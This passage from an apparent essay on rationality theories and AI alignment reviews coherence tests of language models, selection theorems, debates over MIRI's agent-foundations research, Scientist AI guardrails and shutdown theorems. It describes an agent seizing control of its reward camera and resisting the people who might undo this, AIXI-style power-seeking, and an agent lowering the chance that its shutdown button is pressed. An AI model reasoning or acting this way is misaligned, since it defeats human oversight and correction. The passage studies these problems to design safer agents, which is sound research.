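| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is within the range expected by chance. An appeal for effort improved the texts, so the models could evidently write better ones, and the worse work for harmful causes shows that the stated consequences could affect quality. Yet even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not measurably improve the texts. However, a model might not believe that any sponsor exists, and a maximiser of expected utility would then have no reason to try harder. In that case, the worse work for harmful causes might come from training to avoid helping with them.

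Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a worrying ranking is not necessarily a safety problem. This seems right for tasks where the ranking has no effect, but some tasks resemble the original questionnaire. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, with mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that helps to allocate aid could therefore act on its ranking of nationalities even if the ranking never affects how well it writes.

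Other experiments suggest that preferences measured in one way may not match those measured in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the models' choices in the last round of economic games, where they no longer have to plan ahead. The most consistent mismatch concerned how much money the model itself received. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from a model's choices with uncertain results describe its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do.

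### Behaving as if there were a utility function

A utility function can predict a model's choices well without being part of the process that produces them. Mazeika and colleagues looked for one inside the models by training probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the utilities fitted to those choices. This shows that the activations contain information about how the model ranks outcomes. Showing that the model uses this information would require changing the activations and checking whether its choices change to match.

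The researchers also tested whether the fitted utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the forced-choice answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. The model named its highest-utility option in 37% of open questions before this training and in 30% afterwards, measured by its new utilities. This could mean that one set of values guides both forced-choice and open answers. But the model already agreed with the assembly on most comparisons, so many of its open answers might have fitted the new utilities even if the training had not affected them.

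Some researchers think there is no further fact to discover. Xu and Rivera base their measure of goal-directedness on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system is an agent to the extent that describing it as one predicts its behaviour well. They cite a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that calculates the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device with fixed responses. Orseau's group tested it only in small artificial worlds. On Dennett's view, the experiments on effort still matter, because a utility function that predicts choices between outcomes but not effort describes only part of the model's behaviour well.

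### Credences as market prices

Researchers test credences similarly, by asking about logically related events in separate conversations. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee from it, as in a Dutch book. The trader uses an automated market whose prices start at the model's probabilities and change as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves the price of a proposition from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the proposition is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

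With the earlier credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. One proposition is true and the other false whatever the weather, so the trader earns ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4), or about $0.04. This is less than the $0.20 of the original Dutch book because the prices move against the trader. The measure also gives more weight to errors near certainty. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 earn the trader about $0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also wrong by 0.1, earn nearly six times as much.

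Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to eight models from 2024, using questions from forecasting sites and questions they generated from news articles. They counted a check as failed if the trader could earn at least $0.01. The table gives some of the results for the forecasting-site questions. The middle column is for OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The last column gives the correlation between violation size and Brier score across all the forecasters that did better than random guessing. A high correlation means that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores.

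| Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Two wordings of A get the same credence | 56% | 0.57 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 0.68 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 |

More coherent forecasters therefore tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the rule. On the news questions, the correlation was −0.36 for the first rule and 0.71 for the last. The difference may arise because a forecaster that knows nothing can satisfy the first rule by answering 0.5 to every question, but this fails the last rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Averaged over all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49 for the two sets of questions. Error rates on MMLU also correlated with the Brier score, at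 0.55 and 0.38, so better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate.

An experiment with GPT-4o-mini supports this explanation. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompts the model with several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the trader's profit. The forecaster became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others. Its forecasts did not become reliably more accurate either, since making the answers coherent did not supply the missing evidence, as with the desert agent.

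The check on "B given A" compares a model's answers to hypothetical questions, not its credences before and after it learns that A is true, so it doesn't show whether models update correctly either. The models are also two years old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current systems.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They gave 26 versions of models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of digits produced by simple programs. They compared the models' logarithmic loss with that of a basic method that predicts digits from how often each has appeared. A weighted average of predictors that gave this method a weight of 1/10 could never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, the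 best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 symbols, the three best levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which is consistent with an average that gives the method a smaller weight, but the others kept falling further behind. The tested models are much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models might do better.

### World models from good performance

Another approach uses selection theorems, which state that any agent that performs well enough must have a certain structure. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published one in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It applies to an agent that makes good decisions even after someone changes how its environment works, as long as it knows about the change. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that matter to its utility, and that the best decision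 isn't the same under all conditions. In almost all such environments, an observer could work out from the agent's decisions which of the variables relevant to its utility cause which, and with what probabilities.

Suppose a robot has to decide whether to cover a market stall, and covering it on a dry day is as bad as leaving it open in the rain. We tell the robot there is some chance that a roof will keep all rain off the market. As we raise this chance, a good robot covers the stall until the chance reaches 37.5%, then stops. At that point the probability of rain on the stall must be 1/2, so without the roof it is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. We can also push a barometer's needle down by hand and tell the robot. If the robot had learned only that a falling barometer goes with rain, it might now cover the stall for no reason. To perform well after both changes, the robot has to make decisions that reflect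 that barometers don't cause rain.

The theorem also covers imperfect agents. If an agent's expected loss compared with the best decisions is small, the observer can recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the loss. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to find good decisions after such changes.

Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt extended the approach in 2025 to agents whose actions change the environment, in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For each of many multi-step goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. They prove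 that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent meets this standard on longer goals and as the fraction approaches one.

The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose pressing a button opens a hatch 70% of the time, and a robot's goal is either to show a green light and then have the hatch open at most six times in ten presses, or to show a red light and then have it open at least seven times. The second alternative succeeds 65% of the time, so a perfect agent shows red. If we change the limits to at most seven and at least eight, the first alternative succeeds 62% of the time and the agent shows green. From this switch we can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, we could narrow it to between about 0.69 and 0.70. An agent that only pursues immediate results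 never has to make such choices, and Richens and colleagues prove that it need not contain a world model.

Savage also measured credences by finding where an agent's choices switch. But he assumed axioms about preferences, and his theorem allows the agent in the desert to expect rain every day. The selection theorems instead assume that the agent succeeds, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. They also don't require an explanation of why a capable agent would obey the axioms, since developers already try to build agents that succeed at many tasks. However, they don't show that the agent has its own utility function, because the goals come from outside the agent.

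The theorems also assume that the agent performs nearly as well as possible on every goal of a given length and that it can observe its whole environment. No real system meets the first condition, and most real environments don't meet the second. The agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that an observer can calculate one from its behaviour. The theorems don't prove that the agent consults such a model, since an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy them. They also don't imply that a system's stated probabilities are coherent.

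## Would a unique theory of rationality make AI safer?

Trained systems follow the axioms only in part, but a theory of rationality might still help people build safer ones. During the 2010s this hope guided much of the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and argue that even extensive testing cannot justify confidence that a system is aligned.

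One of their examples is an experiment in which a program searched for a circuit that would oscillate. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A system more intelligent than its designers could find stranger shortcuts, and the results could be worse.

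Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a formal understanding of exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why it can be expected to solve it. Explaining why has to wait until such systems exist, but theorists can work on defining the problem now. They compare the task to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because a position does not dictate the next move the way one line of a calculation dictates the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of such a player it would be hard to explain why anyone should trust a practical shortcut.

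Solomonoff induction and AIXI are early attempts to define the problem for intelligence in general, but they leave gaps. Both treat the agent as separate from its environment, although a real machine is part of the world it predicts. They also leave open how to specify goals. Suppose we want a machine to produce as much diamond as possible, and we define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine models the world with quantum physics, someone still has to specify what in that model counts as an atom.

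Soares and Fallenstein don't think people can safely leave such questions to AI. Someone who understands Bayesian inference can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but someone who has never heard of probability could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence, and would have trouble judging the answer.

### Four arguments for the research

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that people gave different reasons for this research and often did not say which one they meant. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments.

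The most modest claim is that the research has some incidental value for safety, even if other research has more. For example, Wei Dai argued that studying decision theory helps people anticipate failures caused by flawed decision procedures.

The deconfusion argument is that alignment is hopeless while people remain confused about agency, as a Moon landing would have been before calculus. The argument doesn't require a final theory. Abram Demski of MIRI said he did not believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world", but was still confused about what people use those words to describe.

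According to the precise specification argument, the research can produce a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. The prediction argument requires more of the theory, which must roughly predict what any agent will do, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made this argument, but John Wentworth does. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things they could never in practice calculate from quantum mechanics alone.

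| Argument | What the research must produce | What a uniqueness proof would add |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights | Little |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts | A reason to stop looking for rival concepts |
| Precise specification | A theory from which people can build at least one safe agent | Assurance that arbitrary choices in the design don't matter |
| Prediction | A theory that covers every agent | Conclusions about agents that nobody has built yet |

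None of the four arguments strictly requires uniqueness, although Daniel Dewey, a critic discussed below, thinks the research would ideally explain why no other description of rational agency is satisfactory. A designer needs only one safe agent. But the designer has to settle many details without evidence, such as which language to measure simplicity in. If a theorem showed that every acceptable choice led to the same behaviour, a safety proof for one choice would cover the rest.

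A unique theory of rationality would help most with predicting what AI agents will be like. If every sufficiently capable agent had to take the same form, a theorist could study that form in advance, even if other people built the agents by methods the theorist had never seen. But it is hard to show that capable agents do take the same form, and Thornley and Bales deny that money-pump arguments can establish it.

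Vanessa Kosoy, who studies mathematical theories of alignment, also thinks the prediction argument is too ambitious. In a comment on Rice's earlier post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), she says that analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. A theorem by the logician Henry Gordon Rice shows that, except in trivial cases, no program can decide for every program whether its output has a given property. Kosoy says one would need at least some constraints on the agent's design. A uniqueness theorem might supply them, but only for agents that satisfy its axioms.

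*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) offers a general argument for studying any aspect of agency that we don't yet understand. An AI that lacks this aspect is probably not capable enough to protect humanity. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because few of the possible designs are aligned and designers are unlikely to find one without understanding how the AI works. The argument assumes that we need an AI to protect humanity, but a more cautious developer might never use an AI for that. The argument also seems too strong for aspects of agency that have little effect on an agent's goals.

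### Theories with arbitrary parts

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI, has suggested asking whether the arbitrary choices in a theory's definition affect its results. Turing's definition of computability does very well on this test, because a machine with more symbols, or with a tape that extends in both directions, computes the same functions. Wyeth would also like a theory to fail gracefully when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Linear algebra is useful partly because most things that engineers want to optimise vary smoothly, so straight lines approximate them well over short distances.

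He adds two criteria. An agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified. The theory should also have a version that a computer can improve by small, continuous adjustments, since almost all modern machine learning works that way.

Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction is robust because data soon outweigh the choice of reference machine. That is too generous, since the choice can reverse any particular prediction, as in the ravens example. He accepts that AIXI is less robust, because Leike and Hutter proved that a bad enough reference machine can ruin its behaviour. He is unsure how much functional decision theory depends on its exact definition, and he knows of no version that a computer could improve by small adjustments. He sees no reason why the best program to run on a physical computer should be the same for two different computers.

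Theories therefore seem to become less robust as they account for more facts about real machines. The most useful theories may not be robust or general. Wyeth considers Markov decision processes less elegant than AIXI and much more limited, but says they have probably been far more useful in practice. Their assumption that only the current state and action matter is exactly true of many games and makes efficient algorithms possible.

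### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence has a simple theory at all. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, so a ball with a mass of 2 kilograms and a speed of 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 units, whatever else is true of it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an animal's fitness, which depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that many people at MIRI thought rationality was like momentum, whereas he thought it was more like fitness. The intelligence of people, animals and neural networks looked messy to him.

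Ngo later made the point by comparing intelligence to biological fitness. One animal can be fitter than another even though there is no such thing as a perfectly fit animal, since a trait like thick fur helps in the Arctic and does harm in a desert. Likewise, one person can be more intelligent than another even if "perfect rationality" has no clear meaning. He doubts, for example, that there is one correct way to turn a person with conflicting moral intuitions into a far more intelligent version of the same person. If the ideal is not well defined, a theorem about it may have little to do with real agents.

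Demski replied that he also expected rationality to resemble fitness more than momentum, but did not think this made the research less important. Biologists have built successful theories on fitness, including kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He accepted that MIRI's research may have overemphasized the perfect limit. But he saw logical induction as a move away from this emphasis, because it describes how a reasoner with limited resources improves.

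Kosoy objected to the comparison itself, pointing out that even momentum lacks a clear definition in some of the curved spacetimes that general relativity allows, and that economists build useful mathematical models of something as vague as demand. Daniel Filan, who is closer to the view that Ngo criticised, hopes for a theory about as neat as electromagnetism. The equations of electromagnetism are simple, but applying them to a particular material requires measuring that material's properties. A theory of this kind could be unique in its general form and still require a lot of measurement for each agent.

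Another participant in the debate recalled the early astronomers who expected the planets to follow a simple curve. They were wrong about circles but closer to the truth than anyone who expected no rule. Ngo answered that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalise, and that the same optimism might fail a sociologist studying what makes people happy. Neither analogy shows which case intelligence resembles. Among the subjects of the theorems, optimism proved justified for computability, but so far not for the search for a single correct prior.

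### Long chains of inference

Rohin Shah doubts that people can reason many steps from an imprecise theory. Anyone who knows that bacteria evolve can infer in one step that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. MIRI's theories would need more steps, because they would have to change how people do machine learning, and the new methods would then have to make an advanced AI safer.

People build things on many layers of theory, but only when each layer is extremely reliable. A programmer who writes "x + y" rarely has to think about the circuits that do the addition. If steps succeed or fail independently, ten steps that each hold 99.9% of the time will all hold about 99% of the time, while three steps that each hold 70% of the time will all hold only about a third of the time. Shah thought theories of rationality would always be too imprecise to support more than one step, though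 he said his confidence in this was weak.

Several people replied that the number of steps is not the main problem. In a comment on Rice's post, David Manheim argued that it matters more whether we can measure how much accuracy each step loses. Economists still use a model of perfectly rational buyers, which they know is false, because they have some idea of how inaccurate it is. Filan pointed out that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for failures.

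Demski compared the problem to computer security, where a good argument needs a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an accurate model of every attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions must be true of the system people actually build, and that a theory several steps away from that system can't provide much confidence in them.

Kosoy's own plan is meant to shorten the chain. Ideally, researchers would define alignment mathematically and prove that a practical algorithm is aligned. If they can't, they could prove it for an impractical algorithm and then argue less formally that a practical one resembles it. Her example is Q-learning, a method for learning the value of actions, which provably converges to the right values under certain conditions. Engineers designed deep Q-learning by analogy, using a neural network, and the proof does not apply to it. Shah was more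 optimistic about this plan because it is about the AI system itself. The plan also doesn't need a unique theory, since one good algorithm would be enough.

### Dewey's estimates

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) estimated only about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research, he lowered the estimate to about 10%. He still agreed that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI should reason. Dewey led research on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant.

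One of his reasons was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The expert system MYCIN is a partial exception. Heckerman and his colleagues used Cox's requirements and probability theory to expose a contradiction in its certainty factors, along with assumptions its builders had not noticed. But those axioms covered only one part of the program, and Bayesian networks, rather than a uniqueness proof, made the probabilistic alternative practical.

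Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. He admitted that this might be partly because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He thought professional philosophers had ignored MIRI's work on decision theory for such reasons, though he considered it a significant advance. But he had consulted technical advisers at length about the AI research and trusted their low opinion of it.

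Finally, he expected more from training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system would reach a harmful decision only through steps that people had endorsed. He also expected that if advanced AI came soon, it would resemble the machine learning of 2017 more than any axiomatic design. He was largely right, since today's leading systems are neural networks trained on text that people wrote. But their success does not show that people would endorse each step of their reasoning.

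Soares and Fallenstein anticipated that powerful AI systems might arrive before the theory needed to make them safe. They saw this as a reason to start early, because ordinary AI research might never produce that theory. Demski later accepted that the research might not be ready in time, but he worked on it anyway because he was even more pessimistic about trying to make AI safe without it.

### Optimal agents that seize their reward

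A correct and precise theory could still describe a dangerous agent. The theorems that support maximising expected utility don't specify the utilities, so they apply equally to an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to spread it. AIXI's goal is to receive reward, which may not measure what its designers care about. Soares and Fallenstein warn that agents that score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence are likely to be those that seize control of their own observations. Punishing such attempts would only encourage an agent to behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

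Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this argument in 2022. They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is the number on the box, and that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera.

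Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5 and normally earns 0.8 a day. If it spends a day on the test and neglects its work, the number on the box falls to 0.6. Its expected reward for that day is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as on a normal day. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can earn an extra 0.2 on every later day. It will therefore try the paper and find that it works. From then on, people who might remove the paper are a threat to its reward, and it has a reason to use any resources it can get to stop them.

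The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent is good at forming hypotheses and that nothing in its design strongly favours the intended one. It applies whether or not we know which states of the world are good, since the magic box already supplies that information. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) conclude that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward it was given, and they look for a more general class of agents.

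Uniqueness could make this problem worse. If all capable agents had to resemble AIXI, nobody could avoid the problem by building a different kind. A proof that they must resemble AIXI would still be a valuable warning, and might persuade people not to build such agents. A theory of rationality might also help careless developers as much as careful ones. Dai cited this as a reason for giving up his own research on decision theory, and Demski accepts that the knowledge needed for alignment could speed up AI development generally.

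### Do trained agents converge towards AIXI?

In July 2026 a new organisation, AIXI Labs, announced a safety programme that relies on something close to uniqueness. Its founders believe that reinforcement learning agents that keep learning and pursue long-term rewards converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If so, we could use results about AIXI to learn about systems that don't exist yet. The founders plan to study cautious variants of AIXI, then test the most promising safety methods in agents based on language models.

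Some researchers choose AIXI partly because simpler theories leave out the danger of permanent mistakes. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning often assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so they can't be used to study how it should learn to avoid catastrophes. AIXI's environments can contain traps that the agent can never escape.

AIXI Labs says its convergence claim needs more rigor, and it is unsure how agents approach AIXI and how closely. It does not know how best to model an agent that reasons about itself while it improves, or how limits on computing power change the preference for simple hypotheses. There might even be better predictors than Solomonoff's. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove that AIXI really does fail in some of the ways commonly alleged when it is used to model an agent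 inside its environment. Wyeth, a founder of AIXI Labs, provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is just the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

A commenter on the announcement sees little reason to believe that the agents companies train are getting closer and closer to AIXI, although one can define a series of agents that does so. AIXI takes its reward as given and maximises it, whereas developers use reward as a signal for the behaviour they want and abandon methods that fail to produce it. After pretraining, they reward a model for separate tasks, whose results they find relatively easy to judge. The commenter expects developers to move to longer tasks only if they can still get the behaviour they want.

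In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* and his replies to comments on it, Wyeth addresses a related objection, that AIXI has the goal its designers specify, while a trained network may acquire a different one. A network might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training, and continue to pursue it when it no longer leads to reward. Wyeth takes this possibility seriously, but he argues that developers want systems that work for weeks and keep learning, and that such systems will have been rewarded for seeking reward across a very wide range of tasks. A network that generalises well enough to be dangerous might also generalise to pursuing reward itself.

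This argument is about incentives, and only experiments could show whether networks respond to them in this way. The small language models that Zenil and colleagues tested mostly did not predict like Solomonoff induction. Wyeth concedes that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. He therefore expects only guarantees that survive constant factors to carry over to real systems, and thinks such factors would probably ruin an attempt to give an AI human values. The two machines that disagreed about the twenty-first raven differed by a constant of just one bit. Wyeth has more hope for an agent that does limited damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals.

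### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different use for a single ideal of rationality. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would assign credences to many theories, starting from a prior that favours shorter ones, and answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Developers could also use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high.

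Uniqueness matters to the proposal because the training objective is supposed to have only one best solution, the Bayesian posterior (the credences that result from updating the prior on the data). Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to this solution. An ordinary agent may earn reward in ways its designers did not intend. But if a system can improve only by getting closer to the correct probabilities, there should be less room for a hidden goal.

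The posterior is unique only once someone has chosen a prior. Suppose two theories fit all the data equally well, and a proposed action is harmless according to one and disastrous according to the other. If the harmless theory is 10 bits shorter in the language chosen to describe the theories, the probability of disaster is about 0.1%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit allows the action. In another language the disastrous theory might be 10 bits shorter, which would make the probability about 99.9%, and each posterior is correct given its prior. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues studied a more cautious rule that relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. This reduces the problem, but the prior still has to give the true theory enough weight for it to count as plausible.

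Training also stops before a network reaches the best solution, and networks with almost the same average loss can differ greatly on rare questions. Suppose one question in a million concerns a disastrous action. The correct probability of harm is 0.999, but the network gives 0.001, and it answers every other question perfectly. The error raises its expected logarithmic loss by about 10 bits on that question, but by only 0.00001 bits averaged over all questions. Developers monitoring average loss would hardly notice the error, even though the guardrail would let the disastrous action through.

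## Can giving up an axiom make an agent safer?

A designer who fears that an expected utility maximiser would seize its reward or resist shutdown could deliberately build an agent that violates one of the axioms. Such an agent need not behave erratically, because weaker sets of axioms have their own representation theorems. These theorems represent an agent by a set of utility functions or a set of probability functions, whereas the standard theorems allow only one of each.

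### Sets of utility functions

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. They proved that a set of utility functions then represents the agent's preferences. The agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the agent has a preferential gap.

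Two functions are enough for Thornley's example of the lawyer and the musician.

| Job | One function | Another function | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Lawyer with an extra $1,000 | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Musician | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Both functions rank the better-paid legal job above the ordinary one, so the agent prefers it. One function ranks both legal jobs above being a musician and the other ranks both below, so the agent has no preference between being a musician and either legal job, even the better-paid one.

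The uniqueness clause is looser than for a single utility function. We can change the unit and zero of each function separately without changing the preferences represented. We can also add the average of the two functions to the set, because if both rank one lottery at least as high as another, so does their average. Two sets represent the same preferences if they generate the same larger set when we take all positively weighted sums of their functions, add any constants, and include the limits of the results. This agent's set could therefore have two members or infinitely many.

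### Ellsberg's urn and the worst case

Weakening independence leads to sets of probabilities instead. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on drawing a red ball than on drawing a black one, but would rather bet $100 on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, since both of its bets win on yellow.

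In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theorem that allows these choices. Their agent has complete and transitive preferences, but it must obey independence only when the result that two options share is the same in every state of the world. It must also like a coin toss between two equally good options at least as much as either one. Given these axioms and some technical ones, the agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions, and it judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.

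Suppose the agent's utility is the amount it wins, and its set includes every possible mixture of black and yellow balls.

| Bet that pays $100 | Chance of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

The agent makes both of the usual choices, but it also violates full independence. It values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at $0 each, their worst case. Yet it values a coin toss between the two bets at $33, because the toss wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow.

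The utility function is unique up to a choice of unit and zero. Exactly one set of probability functions fits the preferences, provided the set is closed and includes every weighted average of its members. As in Savage's theorem, this uniqueness relies on treating utility as the same in every state. The set also describes the agent more than the urn. Someone sure that there are between 20 and 40 black balls would make the same choices, with worst-case expected payoffs of $22 for black and $56 for red or yellow.

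### Theorems about shutdown

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. This is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can leave the button alone or make its pressing more or less likely. The theorem assumes that the agent:

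- has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available;
- prefers a higher chance of a better lottery;
- doesn't mind swapping parts of a lottery between which it is indifferent;
- predicts its own later choices by reasoning backwards;
- doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

If this agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, it will try to stop the button from being pressed. Suppose it expects a utility of 10 if it stays on and 4 if it shuts down. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50% and its expected utility is 7. If it can lower that chance to 10% without changing either utility, its expected utility is 9.4. An agent with the opposite preference will try to get the button pressed.

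An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would leave the button alone. But if its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference only by being exactly indifferent, and any small improvement to one outcome would then make it prefer that outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) cite another of Thornley's results in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button.

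Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a similar conclusion about trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Suppose one of these functions favours shutting down in a new situation. Swapping its reward for being off with its reward for some state the agent could keep returning to produces another function that is just as likely, and this one favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. Thorstad objects that training affects how agents behave in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption resembles giving equal credence to all the functions in the 19-point example, which makes learning impossible.

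### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thornley calls his proposed condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer making five paperclips in an hour to making four, but no number of paperclips would make it prefer running for two hours to running for one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

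This seems to imply that the agent would sometimes resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that outside a laboratory, every action leaves some chance of every possible shutdown time, so the agent chooses between lotteries over the same shutdown times. He adds several assumptions about competent agents, chiefly that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give up anything of value to make one of them more likely. He then derives a condition he calls Neutrality, under which the agent always chooses an option that is at least as good as the other for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one.

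For example, suppose an agent is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend some of its time changing the shutdown schedule, which would make the chances 30% and 70% but lower the scores to 3 and 8. Its expected score would rise from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would change the schedule. A neutral agent would not, because its draft would score one point lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

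*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger condition, Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it adds up its utilities for the possible shutdown times without weighting them by probability. In the example, it compares 4 + 9 = 13 with 3 + 8 = 11 and leaves the schedule alone. It acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. It can still invest, for instance by giving up 1 point if shutdown comes early to gain 3 if it comes late.

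This rule ranks any two options with the same possible shutdown times, so the agent's preferences are complete in ordinary use. Developers would train gaps into the agent's preferences so that it later ignores its influence on when it is shut down. In use, the agent departs from expected utility by disregarding some of its credences.

### Training agents to be neutral

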